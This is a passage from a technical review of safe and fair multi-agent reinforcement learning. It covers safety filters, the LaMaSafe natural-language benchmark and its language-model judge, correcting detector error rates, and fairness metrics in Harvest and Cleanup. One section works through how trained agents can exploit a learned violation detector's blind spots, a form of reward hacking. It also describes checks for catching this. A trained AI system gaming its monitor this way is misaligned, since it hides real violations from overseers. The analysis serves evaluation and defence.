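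A policy doesn't learn anything from its filter, so it may keep proposing unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues add that a filtered team can stop cooperating or deadlock. Xu and colleagues try to reduce this problem by also using their margin as a training reward and by keeping the filter on while they adapt the policy to new roads.

Researchers can also train a network to act as the filter, but then they lose the guarantee. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, add a learned correction to the actions of a finished MAPPO policy. The network learns to imitate an exact filter, and nothing checks its output. Their abstract claims that the method consistently achieves zero violations, but their results don't support this:

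| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% | −900 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% | −960 |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% | −1,019 |
| MAPPO with learned barrier | 3.3% | 82.9% | −938 |

The learned barrier prevented most of MAPPO's violations and reduced the team's performance only slightly, but MACPO had fewer violations. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, because Deng and colleagues define the violation rate as 1 minus the share of landmarks covered, which would give 17.1% for their own method.

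### What happens between two checks

Xu and colleagues' guarantee applies only at moments when the controller acts. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that checks its position every 0.1 seconds covers a metre between checks, so it could hit a thin post without recording a violation.

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead states the constraint for every instant. In continuous time, the best achievable task cost can jump where a safe path stops being available, and neural networks have trouble learning such jumps. Adding z turns the problem into one whose value changes continuously. Unlike Def-MARL, the method computes z during training, so the agents don't have to search for it in flight.

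Wang and colleagues prove that the value they want to learn is the only weak solution of a particular differential equation, meaning a solution that can have kinks. The proof assumes deterministic motion and limits how abruptly the motion, costs and constraints can change. It shows that the network has a well-defined target, but not that the network reaches it or that the resulting policy is safe. In practice, they also have to learn the equations of motion from data. In experiments on continuous-time versions of the particle and MuJoCo tasks, they report more stable training and better performance than earlier safe methods.

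### The case for a budget above zero

Defenders of expected-cost budgets can reply that zero violations may be impossible. Suppose a gust of wind throws a drone into a wall once in 10,000 flights, whatever the controller does. A zero-violation rule would ground the fleet, whereas a budget of 0.0001 collisions per flight would let it fly. The proofs by Zhang, Li, Xu, Wang and their colleagues don't cover this case, because they all assume that the agents' motion has no random disturbances.

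A budget can also be impossible to meet. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) limits violations with multipliers, but its bound applies only in the long run and only if a central planner could meet the constraints. Still, raising a budget to a level the team can meet is easier than relaxing a rule that allows no exceptions.

The defenders can also object that a team aiming for zero violations may be too cautious to do its job, but the results suggest that much of this caution comes from crude methods and could be reduced without allowing more violations. Deng and colleagues warn that their correction can cause deadlocks in narrow passages, and Xu and colleagues criticise older filters for treating vehicles as larger than they are, leaving too little room in a narrow lane. However, Def-MARL's largest buffer raised the task cost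 by only about a quarter, and the filtered cars were faster than the human drivers.

When a team can't achieve zero violations, an operator can use a chance constraint, such as at most one collision in 10,000 flights. This limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are. Under a 1% limit, team A would pass despite crashing into the crowd, while team B would fail because of its near misses. The operator would also need a limit on severity or a measure of the worst episodes.

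Zero violations is a more realistic target if the agents can always retreat to a safe state. The proof by Xu and colleagues depends on a stationary car being safe. A quadcopter can hover for as long as its battery lasts, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so a team of aeroplanes would need a different fallback, such as circling in separate areas.

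## LaMaSafe: rules written in ordinary language

The tests so far depend on a cost already written in code, such as the one for an Ant that walks too close to a wall. But people usually state rules in sentences, which can be hard to turn into code. Rule 264 of Britain's Highway Code begins "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking" (government page *motorways 253 to 273*). A programmer would have to decide exactly when overtaking starts and ends. The code would also need an exception, because drivers should move out of the left lane, if it is safe, to leave room for people stopped on the hard shoulder.

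LaMaSafe is a benchmark for teams whose rules come as sentences. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduce it together with SMALL, a method that uses language models to estimate the cost. A similar benchmark for single agents, HazardWorld, already existed, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built for *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. LaMaSafe has three environments:

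- In LaMaSafe-Grid, agents look for coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, water and grass. The rule determines which of these they must avoid.
- In LaMaSafe-Goal, simulated robots travel to targets while avoiding blue circles, green cubes or one another.
- In LaMaSafe-Highway, five learning cars share a motorway with five other cars and must follow one of four Highway Code rules, including Rule 264. Breaking the rule costs 1 and a crash costs 5.

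Some of the rules are deliberately indirect. In one grid rule, the agents have magic shoes for lava and meadow but can't swim, so they have to avoid water. A rule in LaMaSafe-Goal warns robots about "the pools of the sky fallen to earth", meaning the blue circles.

However, the rules vary much more in wording than in meaning. Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint lists 83 rules for the grid, and every one permits lava and grass, forbids water and warns against collisions. One of the grid's two layouts is full of lava except for a narrow safe path, but agents that may walk on lava don't need the path. If the 2026 experiments used the same list, the grid mainly tests whether a method can recognise many wordings of one rule.

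### From a sentence to a cost

SMALL estimates a cost for every agent at every step, as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, a large language model shortens the rule, for example to "Avoid the collisions; Avoid the Blue Hazard Zone".
2. An encoder based on the language model BERT converts the short rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A hand-written program describes what the agent observes, such as a hazard zone 3 metres to the north. The encoder converts this description into an embedding too.
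4. SMALL computes a score s from the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is near 1 if they are closely related and near 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Another language model, the judge, receives the rule and the description and answers whether the agent has broken the rule. Its answer, v, is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The predicted cost is then

ĉ = v × max(0, s).

Wang and colleagues fine-tune the encoder beforehand on groups of three rules. Two of the rules mean the same thing, such as two ways of forbidding blue circles, while the other concerns something else, such as collisions. The encoder learns to minimise

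max(0, α + d(E₁, E₂) − d(E₁, E₃)),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. This reaches zero once the unrelated rule, E₃, is farther from E₁ than the matching rule, E₂, by at least the margin α.

SMALL counts similarity towards the cost only if the judge answers yes. Similarity alone would be a poor measure of cost, because the description of a robot keeping well away from a blue circle can closely resemble a rule about blue circles. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a related weakness in reward models that use cosine similarity, which gave high rewards even to deliberately manipulated pairs of instructions and behaviour.

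SMALL then uses the predicted cost in training much as MAPPO-Lagrangian uses the true cost. But a budget on predicted cost doesn't directly limit the number of violations. If the judge detected every violation and each had a score of 0.6, a budget of 3 would allow five violations. The formula also doesn't weight a crash five times as heavily as a lane violation, although the benchmark does.

With SMALL, an engineer doesn't have to code each rule, but still has to write a program that describes everything a future rule might refer to. The grid descriptions in the 2024 preprint don't mention other robots, so a judge that relied on them couldn't detect a collision. The 2026 version refers to the states of neighbouring agents, which may fix this problem. The grid descriptions also contain "Hazard detected!" when a robot stands on lava, even if the rule permits lava, which could easily lead a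 judge to raise a false alarm.

### Fewer violations, by the simulator's count

Wang and colleagues evaluate the trained teams on ground-truth violation counts, which the simulator computes from its own records. Neither SMALL nor the baselines receive these counts during training. The table shows averages over three runs with two agents, each controlling a four-legged robot, on the easiest LaMaSafe-Goal layout.

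| Method | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers instead of the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| No fine-tuning | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| No rule-based filtering of the descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| No yes-or-no answer from the judge | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three quarters and reward by 7%. It also reduced violations in the other environments. Rewards on the grid were similar to the baselines', but on the motorway they were sometimes 10% to 15% lower. The reward figures for LaMaSafe-Goal are hard to interpret because the paper defines reward as the negative of the distance to the target, which can't be positive.

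The baselines, MAPPO and HAPPO, receive the rule's embedding as an input but are not penalized for breaking the rule. The comparison therefore shows only that SMALL's predicted cost is better than no cost, which is a fairly weak test. Only the 2024 preprint includes a better comparison, against Lagrangian methods that receive the true cost. With four agents on the hardest layout, SMALL mostly performed about as well as those methods or slightly worse.

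Wang and colleagues conclude from the test with random numbers that SMALL improves because it understands the rule. But a random embedding has a cosine similarity close to zero with almost any text. If the score follows that similarity, the predicted cost is also close to zero, and the team has little incentive to avoid violations. A better test would give SMALL a readable rule about the wrong hazard.

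It is also unclear which judge produced these results. The 2026 paper names Qwen3-0.6B, while the preprint names Llama3-8B, which is more than ten times as large. But both report the same results for SMALL and its components, apart from rounding.

Wang and colleagues state that SMALL provides no formal safety guarantees and that violations do not fall to zero. They suggest adding shields or barrier functions, like the filters for cars and drones. But most such filters need an exact safety margin, so someone would still have to translate at least part of the rule into code.

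### What a detector's mistakes do to the violation rate

Without ground truth, a researcher might use the judge's answers to estimate how often the team breaks the rule. Suppose that 5% of episodes contain a violation, and that the judge flags 90% of those but also 2% of safe episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, it flags 45 of the 50 that contain a violation and 19 of the 950 safe ones. The estimated rate is therefore 6.4%, higher than the true 5% even though the judge missed five episodes with violations.

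With θ for the true rate, q for the share of violations that the detector catches and f for the share of safe episodes that it flags, the reported rate is

p = qθ + f(1 − θ).

If the true rate fell from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.4% to 2.9%. A team that never broke the rule would still appear to break it in 2% of episodes. But anyone who knows q and f can solve for the true rate:

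θ = (p − f) / (q − f) = (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.05.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models that grade other systems. Researchers must estimate q and f from examples with known labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The estimate becomes unstable when q is close to f, because the detector then flags safe and unsafe episodes almost equally often.

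A detector that checks every agent at every step needs a very low false alarm rate per judgement to keep the rate per episode at 2%. With two agents, LaMaSafe-Goal requires 2,000 judgements per episode. If mistakes were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per judgement would flag 86% of safe episodes, and flagging only 2% would require about one false alarm per 100,000 judgements. Real mistakes probably cluster, since consecutive steps look alike, so the problem may be less severe.

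Wang and colleagues don't report SMALL's error rates, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports them for a single-agent predecessor. The predecessor flags a violation when the similarity between rule and observation exceeds a threshold. On one grid layout, it caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its flags were correct. Without fine-tuning, it caught only 86.6% of violations. On another layout, asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked less well than the predecessor did. Those models are now old, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

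### When training exploits the mistakes

The detector's error rates depend on how the agents behave, and training changes their behaviour. Suppose a rule requires robots to stay at least 1 metre from a hazard, but the program that describes their surroundings rounds distances to the nearest metre. The judge can catch a robot that passes at 0.3 metres, which is rounded to 0, but not one that passes at 0.6 metres, which is rounded to 1.

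If most violations are initially very close passes, training penalises them and the robots move farther out. Some may stop at 0.6 metres, where the short cut still saves time and no longer incurs a predicted cost. The table shows a case in which the robots break the rule as often as before:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of violations detected | 90% | 10% |
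| Share of safe episodes flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Reported violation rate | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Rate corrected with the old error rates | 5% | 0.5% |

The correction makes the problem worse here because it assumes the detector still catches 90% of violations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates across models requires this kind of assumption. If the robots also learned to avoid false alarms, the reported rate would drop to 0.5% and the corrected rate would be negative, so evaluators could at least tell that something was wrong.

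Learned rewards can fail in a similar way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut using rewards from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. But in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), training on a learned reward also increased the true reward, and no such exploitation appeared within the training budget.

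SMALL's true violations fell, so the training didn't just hide them. But SMALL may still have exploited errors in its predictions. In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes outperformed methods with the true cost because its predictions classed risky but rewarding moves as acceptable. Lou and colleagues suspect that their own method made the opposite error, and that false alarms may have made the agent more cautious and therefore safer. Neither team tested its explanation.

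### Checking the trained team

In a simulator, the most direct check is to plot the predicted cost and the true violation count together throughout training. If the predicted cost falls and the true count doesn't, the policy is exploiting the detector.

If nobody can code the rule, people can label a random sample of episodes from the trained team. The sample has to include episodes the detector didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. If 5% of episodes break the rule, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. Estimating q takes far more labels, since 1,000 labelled episodes would contain only about 50 violations. A convenience sample can also mislead if the detector makes more mistakes in dangerous situations, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*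 (2026) describes for online content.

This check is needed even when the reported rate is near zero, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for language-model agents that handle transactions. Adjusting the detector can also help. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged whether robots had succeeded labelled too many failures as successes when it answered yes or no. Requiring a probability above 80% for "yes" greatly reduced these errors on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. A similar threshold for reporting violations would reduce false alarms but could make the detector miss more real violations.

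The check should also measure task performance without the learned signal. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained single driving agents with a bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. In one racing task, the average return was 31.8 with the bonus included and 0.06 in a separate evaluation without it. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with no cost and very little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove. In the easiest setting, the share of episodes above four times the permitted cost rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

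Even an independent count can leave out part of a rule. The written rules in LaMaSafe-Goal forbid collisions and contact with blue circles, and the 2026 version describes a cost for each. But the main text of the 2024 preprint defines the reported cost as the number of contacts with hazards. Under that definition, robots could keep colliding with each other without increasing the cost.

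## Harvest and Cleanup: measuring unequal rewards

Even a perfect count of violations doesn't measure how a team divides its rewards. In the parcel example, policy B gives the three robots rewards of 25, 5 and 0, and no rule about lanes or doors forbids that. Researchers often study such divisions in two simple games, Harvest and Cleanup. In both games, each agent earns its own reward, and a group can do well while some of its members get almost nothing.

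### Two games about apples

In both games, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, and faster when more are left. An agent that strips a patch bare gets its apples straight away, but the whole group loses the later harvests. In Cleanup, apple growth depends on a river that keeps filling with waste, and it stops when pollution passes a certain level. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from picking, so some agents have to clean while others pick apples.

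Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied an early version of Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents there could hit one another with a beam that put the target out of the game for a while. The researchers described each group with four measures, which later work on these games has often reused:

- efficiency, the group's total reward per time step;
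- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns;
- sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards;
- peace, the average number of agents that are not sitting out after a hit.

If a group picks apples steadily for 500 steps, its sustainability is about 250. If it strips the orchard in the first 100 steps, its sustainability is about 50. But a group can keep harvesting to the end and still do poorly. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) simulates a fishery where a boat catches more for the same effort when there are more fish. If fish are plentiful enough, every boat can fish at full effort without wiping them out, but the stock and the catches stay low.

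### Gini and Jain

For N agents with returns r₁ to r_N, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ rᵢ).

Under policy B the three pairs of robots differ by 20, 25 and 5. Each difference appears twice in the double sum, so G = 100/180, or 0.56. Jain's index, which comes from computer networking, runs the other way, with 1 for perfect equality:

J = (Σᵢ rᵢ)² / (N Σᵢ rᵢ²).

For policy B, J is 900/1,950, or 0.46. If k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, J is k/N. A value of 0.46 for three robots is therefore equivalent to about 1.4 of them sharing all the parcels equally.

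The range of both indices depends on the size of the group. If returns are never negative, G can't exceed 1 − 1/N and J can't fall below 1/N. The maximum G for three robots is 0.67, so policy B's 0.56 is close to it, but the same value among a hundred agents would be far below their maximum of 0.99. If every return is zero, both formulas divide zero by zero.

Suppose the environment now gives every robot an extra 10 reward per episode, whatever it does. Policy B's returns become 35, 15 and 10, and its Gini falls from 0.56 to 0.28, even though the gaps between the robots' returns are unchanged. If episodes have a fixed length, the bonus doesn't change any agent's incentives, so the robots behave as before. (If episodes could end early, a bonus added at each step would give agents a reason to prolong them.) Gini coefficients from two environments are therefore comparable only if a return of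 zero means the same thing in both.

The result also depends on the period over which rewards are summed. Danassis and colleagues gave their simulated fishers a signal with no built-in meaning, such as a repeating sequence of numbers. In one run with four fishers, two learned to fish at some values of the signal and the other two at the remaining values. Half the group gets nothing in a single step, but the fishers' total rewards may be about equal over the episode.

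### Scores that combine the total with its division

The Gini and Jain indices measure only how evenly rewards are divided. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) contrasts such indices with social welfare functions, which combine the agents' returns into one score that also rises when the total return increases.

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) sets out three conditions for a fair solution. It should be efficient, meaning that no other solution makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It should be impartial, treating identical users alike. It should also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which says that a fair measure should prefer the result of moving some amount from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, as long as the amount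 is smaller than the gap between them.

The generalised Gini welfare function meets all three conditions. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum,

W = w₁r₍₁₎ + w₂r₍₂₎ + … + w_N r₍N₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0,

where r₍₁₎ is the lowest return and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.5. By this measure, policy B is as good as giving every robot 6.5. If the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 instead, the score equals the average return times 1 − G, which is how the function connects to the ordinary coefficient.

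The table applies these measures to policy B and to three changes in its returns.

| | Returns | Total | Gini | Jain | Generalised Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Policy B | 25, 5, 0 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 6.5 |
| Robot 1 gives 5 parcels to robot 3 | 20, 5, 5 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Robot 1 drops 20 parcels in a canal | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
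| Every robot gets a bonus of 10 | 35, 15, 10 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 16.5 |

The Gini coefficient and Jain's index are the same for the transfer and for the parcels in the canal, but the welfare function has a different value for each. The bonus raises the welfare function by exactly 10, so the difference between policies A and B stays at 3.5 if both receive it.

Alpha-fairness, the other common welfare function, began as a way of sharing bandwidth among users of a network. It adds up a transformed version of each return:

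U_α(r) = r^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and ln r if α = 1.

At α = 0 this is team return. A larger α gives more weight to agents with low returns, and as α approaches infinity only the lowest return matters (max-min welfare). With α = 0.5, policy A scores 19.0 and policy B 14.5. Policy B would need about 52 parcels, divided in its current proportions, to match the score policy A gets with 30.

The case α = 1, called proportional fairness, is a popular compromise. It sums the logarithms of the robots' rewards, so a policy that gives any robot zero reward, as Policy B does, scores minus infinity. Policy B therefore ranks below a team whose robots earn 0.001 each and ties with a team that earns nothing because it never leaves the depot. The same happens for any α above 1.

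Researchers usually add a small constant ν to every return before taking the logarithm, and the ranking then depends on ν. Policy B scores the same as giving every robot a return of 4.4 when ν = 1, 2.2 when ν = 0.1, and 0.5 when ν = 0.001. Nothing about the robots determines which value of ν is right. The constant is in effect another bonus, so a paper that reports an alpha-fair score for agents with returns near zero should also report ν.

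### Training agents on a fair objective

A team can train directly on such a welfare function. Yao-hua Franck Xu, who was not involved in the work on vehicle filters, led two papers that do so. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, published in February, let each agent i maximise

log Vᵢ + a × (sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents j),

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return and a is its level of altruism. At a = 0 an agent cares only about itself. At a = 1 all agents share one proportionally fair objective.

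For a two-player dilemma, the paper derives how much altruism makes cooperation stable. Suppose both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 2 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the level of altruism, a, is at least log(5/4)/log(4/1), or 0.16. If the betrayed partner gets 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 0.04, because the logarithm penalizes near-zero payoffs so heavily that even a slightly altruistic player will avoid causing one.

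In June, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to any α and gave it a stronger theoretical basis. Their team maximises the average of Σᵢ U_α(ν + Vᵢ) over starting states. They build on HAPPO and on HATRPO, a similar method with a trust region. Both normally use the team's advantage, which the fair versions replace with

A_F = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α,

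where Aⱼ is the advantage for agent j's own return and Vⱼ is its expected return from the start of the episode. An agent that already does well has a large Vⱼ, so its further gains count for less.

The weights can become very uneven. With ν at 0.1, the paper's setting, and two agents with expected returns of 25 and 0, a gain to the second counts about 16 times as much as a gain to the first at α = 0.5, 251 times as much at α = 1 and about 4,000 times as much at α = 1.5. The whole team's learning then depends on noisy estimates for whichever agent is doing worst. The paper reports that performance deteriorated for α above 1 and gives much the same explanation.

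They prove that an idealised version never lowers the fair objective, and that the policies it converges to are Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the objective alone. One inequality in the proof is wrong because it bounds the gain from a new policy using only the states the old policy visits, so it misses gains in states that only the new policy reaches regularly. The equilibrium result doesn't depend on this inequality, because once the policies have converged, no single agent's action improves the objective in any state.

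But as in Go or Wait, agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as one where nobody cleans the river because a single cleaner can't keep it clean enough for apples to grow. The proof also requires positive rewards and agents that see the full state.

A fair choice now can also depend on what happened earlier. If robot 1 earned 10 in the morning and robot 2 earned nothing, a planner who cares about the whole day should favour robot 2 in the afternoon, while one who counts rewards only from noon should treat them equally. Siddique and colleagues point out that standard dynamic programming fails for this reason, at least when later rewards are discounted. The June method handles this dependence by letting the weights depend on the starting state throughout the episode.

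Because the method uses expected returns, it also ignores inequality caused by luck after the episode starts. If a fair die roll during the episode decides which of three robots gets all 30 parcels, each robot has an expected return of 10, and the objective treats this as perfect equality. Yet the Gini coefficient within every episode would be 0.67. This per-episode figure is probably more relevant for people who play once.

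### Did fairness cost apples?

The February experiment used Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. By the end of training, the group picked about 120 apples per episode with the proportionally fair objective, and all seven agents got similar amounts. The group picked about 40 when the objective was the total. Only two agents learned to harvest in that case, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

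The harvest was three times larger with the fair objective because the baseline failed to learn. An algorithm that fully maximised the number of apples would pick at least as many as any other. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure to each agent's training signal, which included the rewards of six others regardless of what the agent itself had done. The fair weights strengthen the signal from an agent's own apples when it has few.

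Consistent with this, the agents did better with a little selfishness. They harvested the most apples at an altruism level of 0.7. Of the fair versions, full altruism produced the fewest apples and the least equal division. The harvest also fell at 0.2, because too few agents were willing to clean.

The June paper compared its methods with stronger baselines, HAPPO and HATRPO trained on total reward, and the large difference disappeared. In Harvest, the fair versions picked slightly more apples than these baselines and had lower Gini coefficients. In Cleanup, they were also fairer, but the gain in apples was minimal. The February method, which has no guarantee of steady improvement, picked more apples than the June methods in Cleanup and about matched the better of them in Harvest, so there is no evidence yet that the guarantee leads to better policies. Both papers shade their plots with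 the highest and lowest values in a moving window of training, which doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds, so small differences in either paper may be noise.

Kim and Sycara (2025) report averages over four seeds in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. They placed two of the four agents near the apples and two farther away, which makes an unequal outcome more likely. Their method, FCGrad, computes two directions in which an agent could change its policy, one that raises the agent's own return and one that raises the group's average. If the two directions conflict, FCGrad follows the one for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the two directions.

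| Training method | Cleanup: Gini | Cleanup: Jain | Harvest: Gini | Harvest: Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's return only | 0.558 | 0.432 | 0.182 | 0.882 |
| Own return only | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.136 | 0.936 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.497 | 0.087 | 0.973 |
| Weighted average, conflicts ignored | 0.266 | 0.801 | 0.146 | 0.928 |
| FCGrad | 0.223 | 0.835 | 0.093 | 0.959 |

In Cleanup, agents trained on the group's return settled into fixed roles, with one picking most of the apples and another mainly cleaning. FCGrad achieved a similar average return with less than half the Gini coefficient. Most of that reduction came from mixing the two directions, since the plain weighted average alone lowered the coefficient to 0.27. In Harvest, FCGrad produced a higher average return and a more equal division than training on the group's return. A theorem in the paper implies that all agents'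 returns eventually become equal, but it assumes that conflicts keep recurring, and the coefficient did not reach zero in either game.

In Kim and Sycara's third game, Unfair Coins, making the agents' returns more equal necessarily lowers the team return. A green agent and a red agent each receive 1 for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's return by 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green. The next table gives the expected returns when the agents pick up all of 32 coins and red takes some of the green ones.

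| Green coins that red takes | Green's return | Red's return | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest total) | 30 | 2 | 32 | 0.44 |
| 4 (proportionally fair) | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 7 (equal) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

Full equality lowers the total by 44%, and proportional fairness lowers it by 25%. FCGrad's agents ended up with nearly identical returns and a coefficient of 0.01. Whether that was the best outcome depends on how much of the total one is willing to give up for equality, which the coefficient doesn't measure.

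The indices also go outside their normal range in this game. For two agents with no negative returns, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.5, yet Kim and Sycara report 0.509 for agents trained only on their own returns, so at least one return must have been negative. With returns of 10 and −6, the coefficient would be 2, which can't sensibly be interpreted as a degree of inequality.

### Whose returns are they?

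If one company owns all three parcel robots, policy B's unequal returns don't seem to harm anyone. The robots don't need their returns to live on, and the company collects 30 either way. Danassis and colleagues use similar reasoning to work out the best way to harvest their fishery. They assume a single owner, so only the boats' total effort matters, not how it is divided among them.

Xu and colleagues argue that fairness is necessary because cooperation lasts only if every participant gains from it. This argument is persuasive for participants who can leave, but it doesn't apply to robots that keep running whatever policy their owner installs. The owner may still want to spread the work, for instance to avoid wearing out one machine, in which case the metric should be wear on each machine.

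The objection fails when returns go to different people or firms. Siddique and colleagues treat each component of the reward as a user's utility. Kumar and Yeoh test their method on ridesharing and on allocating help to prevent homelessness, where an unequal division affects people's lives. The same applies when a language model divides goods among people.

Even then, individual agents may be the wrong units to compare. Suppose firm X owns two of the parcel robots and firm Y owns one. If each robot earns 10, the robots' returns are equal, but X receives twice as much as Y. If Y's robot earns 15 and X's robots earn 7.5 each, both firms receive 15, but the robots' returns are unequal. Kumar and Yeoh's method can add up payoffs either by agent or by group.

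A similar question is whether to count gifts between agents. In some versions of Cleanup, agents that pick apples learn to give part of their reward to those that clean. Kim and Sycara leave these gifts out because they aren't part of the task's own reward, so the cleaners still appear to get nothing. Earlier researchers counted them. If a picker earns 30 and gives 15 to a cleaner, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 without the gift and 0 with it. Counting the gift seems right when the reward is money the cleaner can spend, but not when it is only a number that helps training, because then the gift benefits nobody.

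Returns also don't measure need. For example, equal grants don't leave a single adult and a family of five equally well off. A measure of inequality in returns is evidence about people's welfare only if someone has checked that a unit of reward is worth roughly the same to each person.

### Equality by making everyone worse off

In Kim and Sycara's Harvest experiment, inequity-averse agents divided the apples most equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but they performed poorly. Agents trained only on their own returns also divided the apples more equally than agents trained on the group's total return (0.136 against 0.182), and they too had poor harvests. Xu and colleagues likewise observe that selfish agents can end up equal because they all compete for the same apples at the group's expense.

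Inequity aversion can encourage such outcomes directly. It subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when others earn more than the agent does, and usually a separate penalty when the agent earns more than others. If the first penalty has a weight of 1, the robot that delivers nothing under policy B receives a penalty of (25 + 5)/2 = 15. If it blocked the first robot from delivering more than 5 parcels, its penalty would fall to 5, even though it still delivered nothing.

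Kim and Sycara attribute the poor results to the method's reliance on individual rewards, and they don't test whether agents hold one another back. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had reported in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) that the method helps in games of this kind, so the result in Harvest may depend on the set-up.

Adding an inequality measure to the total doesn't rule out this problem. Kumar and Yeoh describe objectives of the form (1 − β) × total + β × fairness, where the fairness term can be an index such as negative variance. Policy B's returns have a variance of 117, so with β = 0.5 the policy scores (30 − 117)/2, or about −43, while three robots that never leave the depot score 0. A small enough β would reverse the ranking, but the right value changes with the units of reward.

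The generalised Gini function never scores an outcome higher when everyone has less, because all its weights are positive. The same is true of alpha-fairness as long as the returns plus ν stay above zero. Both can still give a higher score to a much smaller total if it is more evenly divided, as proportional fairness does in the coin game. How much total return to give up for equality is a value judgement, so a study that reports a welfare score should also publish each agent's return so that readers can apply their own weights.

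## Measuring the worst-off agent and the worst episodes

A list of every agent's average return shows which agent did worst overall, but not how badly an agent did in a single episode. An agent that gets no return in half its episodes can still have a decent average. A team can also have rare episodes that go badly for everyone, or do well only while its partners cooperate. Researchers call all of these worst cases, so a claim that a method improves the worst case can mean at least four things.

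### Four formulas and one coin

Suppose a coin flip determines which of two agents receives 10 and which receives 0. Let Xᵢ be agent i's return in one episode, X the team's return, and Jᵢ agent i's expected return.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected return | minᵢ E[Xᵢ] | 5 |
| Expected lowest return | E[minᵢ Xᵢ] | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | (1/α) ∫₀^α θ(u) du | 10 |
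| Return with the worst partner | min over π₂ in U of J₁(π₁, π₂) | 0, if agent 2 can rig the coin |

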